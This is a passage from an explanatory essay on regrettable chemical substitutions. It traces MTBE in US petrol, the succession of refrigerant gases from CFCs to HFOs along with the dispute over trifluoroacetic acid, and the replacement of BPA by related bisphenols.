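- the phase-out of lead
- the approval of MTBE in 1979
- a testing agreement with manufacturers in 1988
- new rules for underground tanks, also in 1988
- the oxygen requirement of 1990

The information available to officials changed a great deal over those years, so their decisions do not all deserve the same criticism. When EPA began to phase out lead, no American company had proposed MTBE, and McGarity himself finds it hard to blame the agency for failing to foresee it. By 1979 a chemist could easily have looked up its solubility and smell. An ARCO engineer later testified that any chemical engineer would know that ethers dissolve in water and can contaminate it. The oil companies also knew that their tanks leaked. EPA knew much less about the tanks, and to stop MTBE it would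 have had to start a separate proceeding and prove the danger when hardly any data existed.

By the mid-1980s the industry would have found it much harder to plead ignorance. MTBE had appeared in major leaks in New Jersey and Maryland less than a year after American companies began using it, and by 1984 the industry knew that it travelled faster than other petrol ingredients and could be tasted at very low concentrations. Yet the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, tested only the effects of breathing it. The industry repeatedly rejected tests on MTBE in drinking water that a working group within the institute had suggested. In 1986 ARCO told a federal committee that losses from leaking tanks would be "extremely small".

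EPA staff raised groundwater contamination in the negotiations that followed. But the 1988 agreement required no tests of how MTBE behaves in groundwater, and very few tests of the effects of swallowing it. Later that year EPA allowed petrol stations to install single-walled tanks and gave owners ten years to upgrade old ones, partly because, it said, the technology for cleaning up spilled petroleum was widely available. That was a reasonable claim for ordinary petrol but a poor one for petrol with MTBE. When Congress debated the oxygen requirement in 1990, no one mentioned groundwater.

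The European Environment Agency's explanation, institutional ignorance, fits the 1979 approval and the 1990 vote. It fits EPA's 1988 decisions less well, because staff in the relevant offices already knew that tanks leaked and that petrol contained MTBE. McGarity blames a lack of political will during a period of deregulation. If he is right, better communication between specialists would not have been enough.

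Much of his evidence about the companies comes from exhibits and testimony in a Californian lawsuit against them, and he thanks the law firm Baron & Budd for helping him gather material. Lawyers collect documents to win cases, so the selection may make the industry look more united and better informed than it was. Some documents show hesitation. Shell, for example, considered replacing the tanks at stations that would sell its new petrol, then decided the risk was "manageable".

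A New York jury found Exxon liable for negligence, trespass, public nuisance and failure to warn, and awarded the city 104.69 million dollars for contaminated wells in Queens. Exxon argued on appeal that federal law overrode the city's claims because it had required oxygen in petrol. The Second Circuit's *In re MTBE* (2013) upheld the award, noting that the law did not require any particular additive. But the jury rejected the claim that the product was defective in design, and the trial judge did not let it consider punitive damages. The verdict was therefore against how Exxon sold and handled its petrol with MTBE, and did not establish that no one should ever have used the additive.

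New Hampshire won a larger sum, with a $236 million verdict against Exxon and a further $90 million in settlements with other suppliers, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *State Prevails on $236 Million MtBE Decision Before the NH Supreme Court* (2015). When Exxon appealed to the US Supreme Court, the state argued that only the company had known of the harm and could have prevented it (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2016). This claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence that other oil companies and some EPA staff knew about the danger in the 1980s.

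### The defence of MTBE

The strongest point in favour of MTBE is that it helped to get lead out of petrol. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës criticise the choice of MTBE throughout their chapter but have no doubt that it was better than lead. McGarity agrees that the world is better off, even with the polluted wells, than if cars had gone on burning leaded petrol. This defence applies only to the MTBE used to prevent knock, not to the much larger quantities that refiners added to raise the fuel's oxygen content, which were not replacing lead.

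The evidence that MTBE causes cancer has also remained weak. Rats and mice that breathed or swallowed large doses developed tumours, but some of the rat tumours may depend on a protein that humans lack. In 1998 scientific advisers to the US National Toxicology Program voted 6 to 5 against listing MTBE as a likely human carcinogen. The International Agency for Research on Cancer decided in 1999 that it could not classify the chemical either way. European assessors found no sign that MTBE damages genes in living animals, and toxicologists generally assume that such substances cause no cancer below a certain dose. The appeals court in the New York case noted in 2013 that neither EPA nor the National Toxicology Program had classified MTBE as a human carcinogen. So the well-established harm is foul-tasting water and the expense of replacing or cleaning it. The industry argued that the taste was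 an advantage, because people would stop drinking the water before it could hurt them. McGarity replies that people with their own wells might get used to the taste and go on drinking the water for years.

Some blamed the tanks more than the additive. According to Insurance Journal (2016), Exxon told the New Hampshire jury that the petrol stations and storage sites that had spilled the fuel were at fault, but the jury rejected this. A prominent environmental group cited by McGarity also blamed the crisis on poor regulation of tanks, and European officials took a similar view. A 2001 report to the European Commission found no contamination on the American scale, and the EU relied mainly on stricter tank rules, which it expected to take full effect by 2005.

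The European comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. European petrol contained only about 2.1 per cent MTBE on average in 1999, against about 11 per cent in American reformulated petrol, so less would have escaped even from equally leaky tanks. European countries also did not routinely test groundwater for it. Better tanks would have reduced the damage, but American researchers found that even double-walled tanks with detectors could leak unnoticed if workers installed them badly. Millions of motorists handle petrol every day and some will spill it, so it is sensible to judge an additive partly by what happens then.

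### Ethanol and the wells that remain

California banned MTBE while the federal oxygen rule was still in force. The state asked EPA for an exemption from the rule, but EPA refused. A federal court overturned the refusal in 2003, and the government was still considering the request in 2004. In the meantime, refiners who removed MTBE from reformulated petrol in California had to add another oxygen compound, and the main alternative was ethanol. The state's researchers had found that leaving out the oxygen was cheaper. The federal rule therefore contributed to the choice of both MTBE and its replacement.

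Ethanol solves the main problem with MTBE because microbes digest it easily, although it travels through groundwater about as fast. Microbes seem to prefer it to benzene, so benzene may persist longer, but a benzene plume is still unlikely to spread as far as one of MTBE. Ethanol also makes petrol evaporate more readily, which can add to smog unless refiners blend it with a more expensive base fuel. Burning it produces more acetaldehyde and formaldehyde, both probable carcinogens. Chicago and Milwaukee nevertheless used only ethanol in their reformulated petrol and kept making progress towards the ozone standard.

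Growing crops for ethanol takes land, fertiliser and pesticides, and Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës warned in 2001 that the energy used in production might cancel out much of any saving in greenhouse gases. Switching from MTBE to ethanol may therefore move harm from people who drink from wells near petrol stations to people who live near farms or breathe city air. Comparing the additives only by their effects on groundwater would miss this, much as looking only at exhaust fumes had missed the danger of MTBE.

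Refiners could also have turned to ethers closely related to MTBE. EPA expected these to move through soil and water much as MTBE does, and no one had tested whether the most likely candidates cause cancer. They had not succeeded commercially because they cost more than MTBE. The University of California researchers and the Blue Ribbon Panel recommended that officials examine the effects of any major new additive on air, soil and water before refiners adopt it.

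The effects of MTBE will outlast its use. In the New York case, the jury estimated that contamination in the Queens wells would peak in 2033, 29 years after the state's ban took effect.

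## Refrigerant gases, from CFCs to HFOs

A refrigerator cools food by evaporating a liquid in pipes inside the cabinet, which draws heat out of the air. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which condenses outside the cabinet and releases the heat. Any fluid that boils at a suitable temperature and pressure can work, so manufacturers have been able to replace refrigerants that caused trouble. Each change since the 1920s has dealt with one hazard and introduced another.

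| Refrigerant | Hazard it was meant to remove | Hazard it brought | When scientists knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia, sulphur dioxide | None (they replaced ice) | Poisonous leaks | From the start | Makers switched without a general ban |
| CFCs | Poisoning and fire | Ozone loss, global warming | 1974 and 1975 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| HCFCs | Ozone loss | Less ozone loss, global warming | Before they replaced CFCs | Copenhagen Amendment, 1992 |
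| HFCs | Ozone loss | Global warming | Before they replaced CFCs | Kigali Amendment, 2016 |
| HFOs | Global warming | A persistent acid in water | Before wide use | EU classification of the acid, under way in 2026 |

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) contain chlorine, fluorine and carbon. HCFCs also contain hydrogen, and HFCs contain hydrogen but no chlorine. HFOs (hydrofluoroolefins) are like HFCs but have a double bond between two carbon atoms. Hydrogen and double bonds each make it easier for reactive molecules in the lower atmosphere to attack a gas, so it breaks down sooner.

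### CFCs and the ozone layer

Leaks from early household refrigerators killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who had developed leaded petrol, led the development of CFCs as a safer refrigerant. DuPont began selling them as Freon in the early 1930s. CFCs were not toxic, did not burn and had no smell, and according to MIT Technology Review (2007) they seemed to be the perfect industrial chemical. The European Environment Agency accepts that they were less hazardous, in the conventional sense, than the substances they replaced. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans, foams and cleaning solvents.

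CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, but this also lets them drift up into the stratosphere without breaking down. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl), which attacks ozone (O₃):

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

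Before 1974 this was a case of societal ignorance, though the industry knew it was releasing a great deal of gas. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an invitation that DuPont sent to other manufacturers in 1972. In it, DuPont put worldwide releases at nearly a billion pounds a year and called it prudent to investigate any effects on plants and animals. Nineteen companies then set up a research programme that eventually spent at least 20 million dollars.

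In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory of ozone depletion and called for a boycott of CFC aerosols. A year later Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. The aerosol industry attacked Molina and Rowland, and a trade magazine suggested they were Soviet agents. But some companies, beginning with SC Johnson, sold and advertised aerosols without CFCs, and almost every American company had followed by the time the government banned non-essential uses in 1978. In Mexico the aerosol industry led the change, partly because the alternatives were much cheaper.

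Refrigeration was slower to change. Andersen and colleagues write that between 1976 and 1988 companies in that industry denied the science and claimed that the alternatives were unsafe or did not exist. Evidence of actual damage also emerged slowly. Antarctic research stations recorded an ozone loss of about 20 per cent in 1981, but their scientists did not publish it at the time. A satellite had also detected major losses, but the European Environment Agency reports that analysts set the readings aside as suspect. Japanese scientists published the first report of the seasonal loss in 1984 without recognising its importance. Joe Farman and his British colleagues published their report in May 1985 and blamed CFCs, although they had no proof.

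In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and halons, related gases used to put out fires. The first limits aimed only to halve the use of CFCs by about 2000. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it and allowed governments to tighten it as the evidence improved, which they soon did. According to dates collected by the UK Parliament, developed countries phased out CFCs completely by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. A fund set up in 1990 paid the extra costs of poorer countries.

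### Measuring damage to ozone and climate

A gas's ozone depletion potential (ODP) is the ozone loss caused by releasing one kilogram of it, divided by the loss caused by one kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-11 has an ODP of 1, and a gas with an ODP of 0.05 causes a twentieth as much ozone loss per kilogram.

Global warming potential (GWP) compares a gas with carbon dioxide in a similar way. It is the extra heat that a kilogram of the gas traps over a fixed period, usually 100 years, divided by the heat that a kilogram of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. Suppose a newly released kilogram traps heat at a rate *a*, and the gas has an average lifetime of τ years in the atmosphere. Over *H* years it traps

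*a*τ(1 − e^(−*H*/τ)).

HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, has a lifetime of about 12 years, so about 81% of its warming effect (1 − e^(−20/12)) is over after 20 years. Carbon dioxide lasts for centuries and goes on trapping heat. The GWPs of HCFC-22 and HFC-134a are therefore nearly three times as high over 20 years as over 100.

The table gives one gas of each type, with propane for comparison. The ozone values come from the Montreal Protocol, and the 100-year global warming potentials (GWPs) come from the 2021 assessment by the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists. Multiplying the mass of a leak by the gas's GWP gives the leak's carbon dioxide equivalent.

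| Gas | Type | ODP | GWP (100 years) | Carbon dioxide equivalent of a 1 kg leak |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CFC-12 | CFC | 1 | 12,500 | 12,500 kg |
| HCFC-22 | HCFC | 0.055 | 1,960 | 1,960 kg |
| HFC-134a | HFC | 0 | 1,530 | 1,530 kg |
| HFO-1234yf | HFO | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 kg |
| Propane | Hydrocarbon | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 kg |

Scientists revise these values every few years. More recent model estimates of the ODPs of CFC-12 and HCFC-22 are somewhat lower, and another recent estimate of HCFC-22's GWP is 1,910. The zero for HFC-134a is an approximation, since Andersen and colleagues note that HFCs affect ozone slightly by changing temperatures in the stratosphere. The warming figure for CFC-12 leaves out the slight cooling that comes from destroying ozone, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Daniel, Reimann and colleagues call the size of this cooling highly uncertain in *Scenarios and Information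 for Policymakers*, a chapter of the UN's 2022 scientific assessment of ozone depletion.

### Why HFCs replaced CFCs

Chemical companies had two families of replacement nearly ready, HCFCs and HFCs. HCFC-22 was already used in many air conditioners, and HFC-134a could replace CFC-12 in cars and refrigerators after some changes to the lubricant and parts. Open University teaching material describes HFC-134a and HCFC-141b, a gas used to make foam, as "transitional" compounds. Molecule for molecule, HCFC-141b does about 10 per cent as much damage to ozone as CFCs.

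Governments accepted HCFCs knowing that they damaged ozone, and in 1992 they agreed at Copenhagen to control them too, but with distant deadlines. They brought the schedule forward in 2007, after a team led by the Dutch scientist Guus Velders showed how much the Montreal Protocol was doing for the climate. Most production is now due to end by 2030, with very small amounts allowed until 2040. Concentrations of HCFCs in the atmosphere started to fall in 2021, 34 years after the protocol was signed.

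The warming effect of HFCs was also public knowledge. The IPCC listed a warming potential for HFC-134a in its first report in 1990, and in 1997 the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases, included HFCs. Several considerations nevertheless favoured them:

- **Ozone loss seemed more urgent.** By the time companies were choosing replacements, a hole was opening over Antarctica every spring. Many experts thought that HFCs were necessary for a quick end to CFCs.
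- **HFCs warmed the climate less than CFCs.** By the figures above, replacing a kilogram of leaked CFC-12 with a kilogram of HFC-134a cuts the warming by 88 per cent.
- **They fitted existing practice.** HFC-134a does not burn, so factories and repair workshops did not need new fire precautions.
- **Responsibility was split between treaties.** HFCs do almost nothing to ozone, so they fell outside the ozone treaty, and Kyoto set no limits for developing countries, where demand for cooling was growing fastest.

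Commercial interest mattered too. Critics accused DuPont and the British company ICI of promoting HFCs and HCFCs because they could earn money from patents on these gases but not on propane. Both companies had invested in the new gases and wanted time to recover the money. The accusation is much more plausible than another story of the period, that chemical companies had invented the ozone problem to sell replacements for CFCs whose patents were running out. Andersen and colleagues attribute that story to people who rejected the science, and it fits badly with the industry's long resistance to controls.

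Users of CFCs could also have cut emissions without choosing a new gas. In 1987 an expert team assembled by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that fluorocarbon substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which then sold for 1.30 to 1.75 dollars a kilogram. The team found that containing, recovering and recycling the existing gas would be cheaper and quicker than switching to substitutes. Better containment could not have replaced a phase-out, because equipment eventually leaks or is scrapped, but it could have reduced the need to hurry.

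### The Kigali Amendment

Comparing refrigerants kilogram for kilogram is a good guide to their total warming only if the quantity emitted stays about the same. Based on the figures for CFC-12 and HFC-134a, leaks of HFC-134a would have to be more than eight times as large to cause the same warming. As air conditioning spread, some projections of HFC emissions became alarming. Andersen and colleagues credit a 2009 projection by Velders and colleagues with prompting the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol purely to protect the climate. Developed countries began cutting HFCs in 2019, and developing countries begin later. The amendment requires each country to phase HFCs down to about 15 to 20 per cent of its baseline by the late 2040s.

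Scientists express the warming effect of HFCs as radiative forcing, the extra heat trapped per square metre of the Earth's surface. Daniel and colleagues expect forcing from HFCs to peak at about 100 milliwatts per square metre around mid-century if every country complies with the controls. The highest of the earlier projections without controls exceeded 400 milliwatts in 2050 and kept rising. Daniel and colleagues estimate that HFCs will cause 0.04 °C of warming in 2100 with controls, compared with the usual projection of 0.3 to 0.5 °C without them, so the controls would avoid between about a quarter and half a degree of warming.

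The 0.04 °C projection reflects the Kigali Amendment as well as rules and voluntary measures that some countries and companies had adopted before it took effect. It also assumes full compliance, which the Montreal Protocol has not always achieved. Between 2012 and 2019, unreported emissions of CFC-11 totalled an estimated 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes, enough to delay the recovery of the ozone layer by about a year. The upper projection without controls may be too high, since countries might have limited HFCs in some other way.

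Factories that make HCFC-22, one of the older gases, also produce HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that leak figures for refrigerators do not include. The Kigali Amendment requires them to destroy it "to the extent practicable", but measurements up to 2019 suggested that they were still releasing much of it. Daniel and colleagues calculate that if this continues, HFC-23 could cause about half as much warming by 2100 as all other HFCs combined. The problem will not end when HCFC-22 is no longer used as a refrigerant, because the treaty does not limit its use as a raw material for other products, such as fluoropolymers.

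### HFOs and trifluoroacetic acid

HFO-1234yf now cools many new cars, and other HFOs are replacing HFCs in refrigeration and insulating foam. Their double bond makes them break down in days or weeks, so they trap very little heat. A few HFOs may form traces of HFC-23 when they react with ozone, though researchers found none from HFO-1234yf.

Making HFOs harms the ozone layer because factories use carbon tetrachloride, a strong ozone depleter, as a raw material. The Montreal Protocol controls most other uses of carbon tetrachloride but not this one. Daniel and colleagues estimate that about 4.3 per cent of production escapes, and that production for such uses roughly doubled in a decade. If emissions keep growing at that pace until 2030, the atmosphere will contain about twice as much carbon tetrachloride in 2100 as it would if they stayed level. The losses come from the manufacturing process,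 not the refrigerant's chemistry, so factories could reduce them with better equipment.

A more basic problem is that HFO-1234yf breaks down completely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain washes into soil and water. No known natural process breaks TFA down at a significant rate. A kilogram of HFO-1234yf produces almost exactly a kilogram of TFA, because the two molecules have nearly the same mass. Only about 7 to 20 per cent of HFC-134a molecules form TFA, which gives 0.08 to 0.22 kilograms of TFA per kilogram of gas. HFC-134a also lasts for about 14 years and spreads around the world before it breaks down. HFOs break down much nearer to where they leak, so their TFA is more concentrated there.

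TFA in the environment is increasing, but much of the increase comes from sources other than HFOs. In 2012, when hardly any HFO-1234yf was in use, researchers found about 17 times as much TFA in Beijing's lakes and rivers as ten years earlier. Some pesticides and many other fluorinated chemicals also break down into TFA, and industrial sites release it directly. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) expects reviews of pesticide approvals to cut the amount from farming significantly (*Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) assessment for classification in new hazard classes submitted*). A ban on HFOs alone would slow the accumulation of TFA but not stop it.

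### The dispute over TFA's toxicity

In May 2025 the European Chemicals Agency published a German proposal to classify TFA as toxic to reproduction. In the first week of June 2026 its risk assessment committee agreed unanimously, according to ISPRA's *RAC-77* (2026), a notice from Italy's environmental research institute. The committee recommended three classifications, which Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA committee recommends stricter hazard classification of forever chemical TFA* (2026) lists:

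- toxic to reproduction, category 1B, which European law uses mainly for substances with clear evidence from animals and none, or too little, from people
- persistent, mobile and toxic
- very persistent and very mobile

The last two describe the kind of behaviour that made MTBE a problem in groundwater. Under the first, European labels would warn that TFA may damage an unborn child and is suspected of harming fertility. The committee's opinion is a recommendation, and the European Commission makes the final decision, but campaigners and industry have sometimes described the matter as settled. PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, headlined its response "Confirmed", and Eurovent, which represents makers of cooling and ventilation equipment, wrote that the agency had "officially classified" TFA.

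Agence Europe's *German authorities want to classify trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) as toxic to reproduction* reports that the authorities based their request on TFA's intrinsic danger, not on the actual risk to health. The evidence cited here comes from animals and does not show that TFA has made anyone ill. The European Food Safety Authority used a study of reproduction in rats when it reviewed safe intake levels in July 2026, according to *Trifluoroacetic acid*, a page by the Austrian food safety agency, AGES. Austria is measuring TFA in plant-based foods but has not yet finished its assessment.

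Daniel and colleagues did not expect TFA to harm the environment over the next few decades, but they warned of important gaps in knowledge and recommended monitoring and periodic reviews. Their judgement dates from 2022, before the classification, but the two are compatible because TFA can be toxic at high doses and still do no harm at present concentrations. Critics worry that concentrations will rise for as long as emissions continue, and that people could do little to lower them afterwards. The title of a 2024 paper that PAN Europe cites calls the accumulation "irreversible". If the safe level turns out to be lower than regulators now think, a later ban will not remove the TFA already in groundwater.

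PAN Europe's *Confirmed* claims that governments must now ban every pesticide that releases TFA, although the Commission has not yet adopted the classification. The consequences for refrigerants are less direct, because classifying TFA does not ban the gases that turn into it. The industry body Eurovent asks in *ECHA classifies TFA as highly hazardous* how the classification will affect the restriction that the EU is preparing for PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals.

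HFOs can still be better than HFCs even if TFA proves harmful. Leaking one kilogram of HFO-1234yf instead of HFC-134a avoids about 1,530 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent and adds 0.78 to 0.92 kilograms of TFA. The change does more harm than good only if a kilogram of TFA is more harmful than about 1.7 to 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Nobody can reliably compare the two harms, and the answer may depend on where the TFA falls. Propane avoids both problems, so the choice between it and HFOs depends mainly on fire risk.

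### Hydrocarbons, other designs and doing without

Refrigerator makers knew long before the ozone crisis that propane and similar hydrocarbons work well as refrigerants, but the objection to using them was that they burn. In 1992 the campaign group Greenpeace began working with an East German manufacturer, later called Foron, on a household refrigerator cooled by a mixture of propane and butane. It went on sale in 1993, and other German makers soon switched to isobutane, another hydrocarbon. A household refrigerator needs only a few dozen grams of hydrocarbon, too little to cause a serious explosion in most kitchens. The United States did not approve isobutane for new household refrigerators until December 2011.

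The delay is hard to justify for refrigerators but more understandable for other equipment. Large air conditioners contain kilograms of refrigerant, sometimes inside occupied buildings, and a car's cooling system can break open in a crash. HFO-1234yf is mildly flammable, which weakens the argument that refrigerants must not burn at all, though propane ignites far more easily.

A refrigerant's effect on the climate depends on the refrigerator's efficiency as well as on leaks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a refrigerator uses 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year for 15 years, and that generating each kilowatt-hour emits half a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Its electricity use would cause 1,500 kilograms of emissions. If a new refrigerant made it use 10 per cent more electricity, the extra 150 kilograms would nearly cancel the benefit of avoiding a complete leak of 100 grams of HFC-134a,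 which is equivalent to 153 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Isobutane refrigerators are usually at least as efficient as those with HFC-134a, so efficiency gave little reason to prefer HFCs in kitchens, but it can be decisive where an alternative works badly in a hot climate.

BfR says that hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide, ammonia and air are ready for the market as refrigerants. Ammonia, one of the gases that CFCs displaced, has remained in use in large cold stores and food factories, where trained staff can manage a leak. Using it in homes again would bring back the original danger, but it can be a sensible choice where the public is not exposed.

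Switching from one gas to another was only a small part of what happened after 1987. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 only about 15 per cent of the uses that had depended on ozone-depleting substances had moved to HFCs and other fluorinated gases. The other 85 per cent or so had ended through "not-in-kind" technology, which does the same job by a different method, or through better containment or doing without. Aerosol makers used pumps and cheaper propellants, and electronics factories learned to clean circuit boards with water or to solder them so that they needed no cleaning. The figure may overstate the success, because it is a count of uses rather than tonnes or climate damage, and three of the four researchers behind it have held positions in or around the treaty's institutions. It is still good evidence that restricting a substance need not lead users to adopt a close chemical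 relative.

The European Environment Agency argues that the price of CFCs never included the damage they caused, which gave them an unfair advantage and kept technically better substitutes off the market for longer. HFCs had the same advantage over hydrocarbons as long as nobody paid for the warming they caused.

### A chain of bad substitutes or a series of improvements

The harsher reading of this history is that the industry kept choosing gases from the same chemical family and running into new problems, and that ignorance excuses only the first choice, CFCs. Scientists knew that HCFCs damaged ozone and that HFCs warmed the climate before either became a common replacement for CFCs, and they knew that HFO-1234yf would break down into TFA before most car makers adopted it. At each step, governments judged the new gas by whether it shared the previous one's fault, and the Kigali Amendment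 gave the industry a reason to choose HFOs for their low warming potential alone.

The old gases also remain in working and scrapped equipment for decades after the decision to replace them. Scientists call these stores banks, and each new generation of gas leaves another one to recover. According to an assessment by NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, present emissions of CFCs and HCFCs together cause about as much warming as those of HFCs. Daniel and colleagues calculate that ending all remaining emissions of ozone-depleting substances would restore the ozone layer about 16 years sooner over the middle latitudes and 19 years sooner over the poles.

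The substitutions look better when judged by their total effects. Leaking one kilogram of CFC-12 caused warming equivalent to 12.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 1.5 tonnes for HFC-134a and half a kilogram for HFO-1234yf, and the ozone damage fell to almost nothing. Countries have ended 99 per cent of production of controlled ozone-depleting substances. In slides summarising work that includes the second Late Lessons volume, the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) estimated that acting on CFCs avoided 20 million cases of skin cancer and 130 million cataracts. Over two decades it also avoided greenhouse gases equivalent to 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or nearly 11 billion tonnes a year, about a third of global fossil fuel emissions in the late 2000s. The estimate depends on how fast CFC use would have grown without the treaty, but even a much lower figure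 would far exceed the warming from the HFCs that replaced CFCs.

On this reading, a transitional gas can be worthwhile even when everyone expects to replace it. If governments had waited in 1987 for a refrigerant with no faults, CFCs would have kept accumulating in the atmosphere, where they last for many decades. *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013), a review of the treaty's history, takes a similar position, and its subtitle calls the history an "ongoing science and policy success story".

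Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs and related gases in the first Late Lessons volume, was more critical. In an earlier essay, *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, he credited the prospect of an end to CFCs to "good fortune rather than good judgement" and said that society had overlooked signs of danger. In *Unfinished business of ozone protection*, published in 2007 on the treaty's twentieth anniversary, he rejected the popular belief that the ozone layer had been saved, because much remained to be done.

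The two readings agree on most of the facts but compare the gases with different alternatives. Every later gas was a large improvement on CFCs, but whether it was the best option available at the time depends on the equipment. HFCs were a poor choice for household refrigerators after 1993, because a commercial model without them was already on sale. For car air conditioning in the early 1990s, nobody had an equally safe alternative ready, so HFC-134a may have been the best way to stop using CFC-12 quickly, though it then stayed in new cars for some twenty years. The case for HFOs now also depends on the equipment. Where hydrocarbons, ammonia or carbon dioxide already work, manufacturers seem to have little reason to accept the risk from TFA. Where they do not yet work safely or efficiently, rejecting HFOs may mean keeping HFCs, which cause about 3,000 times as much warming per kilogram leaked.

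## Replacements that closely resemble the banned chemical

Refrigerant makers moved from one fluorinated gas to another partly because the new gas suited the equipment they already made. Makers of plastics, furniture foam and non-stick coatings have also tended to replace a restricted chemical with a very similar one.

### Why manufacturers choose relatives

The same part of a molecule often makes it both useful and harmful. PFAS contain bonds between carbon and fluorine that are very hard to break. These bonds help coatings resist heat, water and grease, but they also keep the chemicals in the environment for a very long time. Bisphenol A (BPA) has a phenol ring at each end, which lets manufacturers link the molecules into polycarbonate, a hard plastic, or into the epoxy resins that line food cans. Oestradiol, the main human oestrogen, also has a phenol ring, which helps it attach to its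 receptor, and BPA can attach to the same receptor. A manufacturer looking for another molecule that links up in the same way is likely to pick one with the same two rings. Bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF) differ from BPA only in what joins the rings.

A close chemical relative of the banned substance is also usually the cheapest replacement. Sweetman points out that true drop-in replacements are rare, and that other substitutes can require large changes to a factory's processes and new performance tests. A chemical that behaves almost like the banned one avoids much of that work.

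Many rules name single substances, so they can also leave out close chemical relatives. In 2024 the US regulator EPA listed two older PFAS, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous under the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay for cleaning up contaminated sites. A federal appeals court upheld the listing in August 2026, and industry groups did not take the case further, according to National Law Review's *EPA’s PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here to Stay*. The listing does not cover GenX, which replaced PFOA in making non-stick coatings, but the court read the law broadly enough that EPA could add other PFAS later.

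### Missing data mistaken for safety

"No evidence of harm" can mean that researchers looked and found nothing or that nobody looked, and buyers and regulators easily confuse the two. By 2015 scientists had published hundreds of laboratory studies of BPA and nearly a hundred studies of people exposed to it. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) found only 32 relevant studies of BPS and BPF combined, of which seven used live animals and none followed people. BPA had a much longer list of suspected harms partly because it had been studied more.

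Hazard information is also lacking for other chemical families. Food Packaging Forum cites a 2022 report in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, examined alternatives to long-chain PFAS in paper and board food packaging and found that the hazards of most were poorly understood or not public. In November 2026 the EU's auditors complained that companies had not registered most PFAS, which left the EU with little information about their dangers, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026), a German news agency report.

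A bottle labelled "BPA-free" may contain BPS, a close chemical relative of BPA. *Regrettable Substitutes and the Brain*, a 2024 review of effects on brain development, calls the label deceptive because it does not disclose the replacement. In most countries, a regulator has to prove that a chemical is hazardous before removing it from sale. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, estimated in 2022 that the EU takes about 20 years to ban a hazardous chemical. A company that switches to an untested relative can therefore expect to sell it for many years, even if it turns out to be harmful.

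The record of a closely related chemical is some evidence of whether a replacement is hazardous, though the strength of that evidence varies a good deal between chemical families. Missing data on the replacement is not evidence of either safety or danger.

### Bisphenol A and its replacements

In the 2000s several governments banned BPA from baby bottles, after studies linked it to cancer, diabetes, and reproductive and developmental problems. Many manufacturers replaced it with BPS and BPF. Rochester and Bolden searched the literature up to June 2014 and collected 17 studies that tested one or both alongside BPA in the same laboratory assay, usually by measuring how strongly the chemical activated an oestrogen receptor in cells. For each result they divided the substitute's potency by BPA's, so a value of 1 means equally potent. The medians and the last column below are calculated from the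 individual results they list.

| Substitute | Oestrogen results | Average potency (BPA = 1) | Median | Range | Results below BPA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BPS | 18 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.01–0.90 | 18 |
| BPF | 17 | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.10–4.83 | 13 |

Rochester and Bolden concluded that BPS and BPF are "as hormonally active as BPA". This is fair for BPF, although three high results account for much of its average. It is too strong for BPS, which was weaker than BPA in every direct comparison of oestrogen activity, typically by a factor of about five. However, two studies of a different route, through receptors on the cell's surface, found BPS roughly as potent as oestradiol. Another experiment found that BPS and BPF raised progesterone but BPA did not, so a test designed around BPA's known effects could miss some effects of the substitutes.

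The animal evidence came from only seven studies, four of rats, two of zebrafish and one of water fleas. Zebrafish that lived for three weeks in water containing BPS laid fewer eggs, and more of their embryos were malformed. In rats, BPS made the uterus grow, a standard sign of oestrogen activity, but the lowest dose was 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, by injection. For a 70-kilogram adult, that would be 1.4 grams a day, far more than anyone gets from food packaging.

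Later reviews have added evidence but have not settled how the substitutes compare with BPA. A 2020 review, *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects*, judged BPS probably worse than BPA for the reproductive system, similar for obesity and metabolism, and less harmful to DNA and the immune system. *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates*, published in 2026, still describes the substitutes as far less studied than BPA.

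Human studies are the weakest part of the case against BPS and BPF. *Exposure to Bisphenol A Substitutes, Bisphenol S and Bisphenol F* (Alharbi, Algonaiman and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies that compared BPS or BPF levels in people's urine with whether they were obese or diabetic. The body clears half of any BPA in about six hours, and if it clears BPS and BPF as quickly, a urine sample reflects only that day's exposure. People who eat a lot of packaged food may also have both more bisphenols in their urine and other reasons to gain weight.

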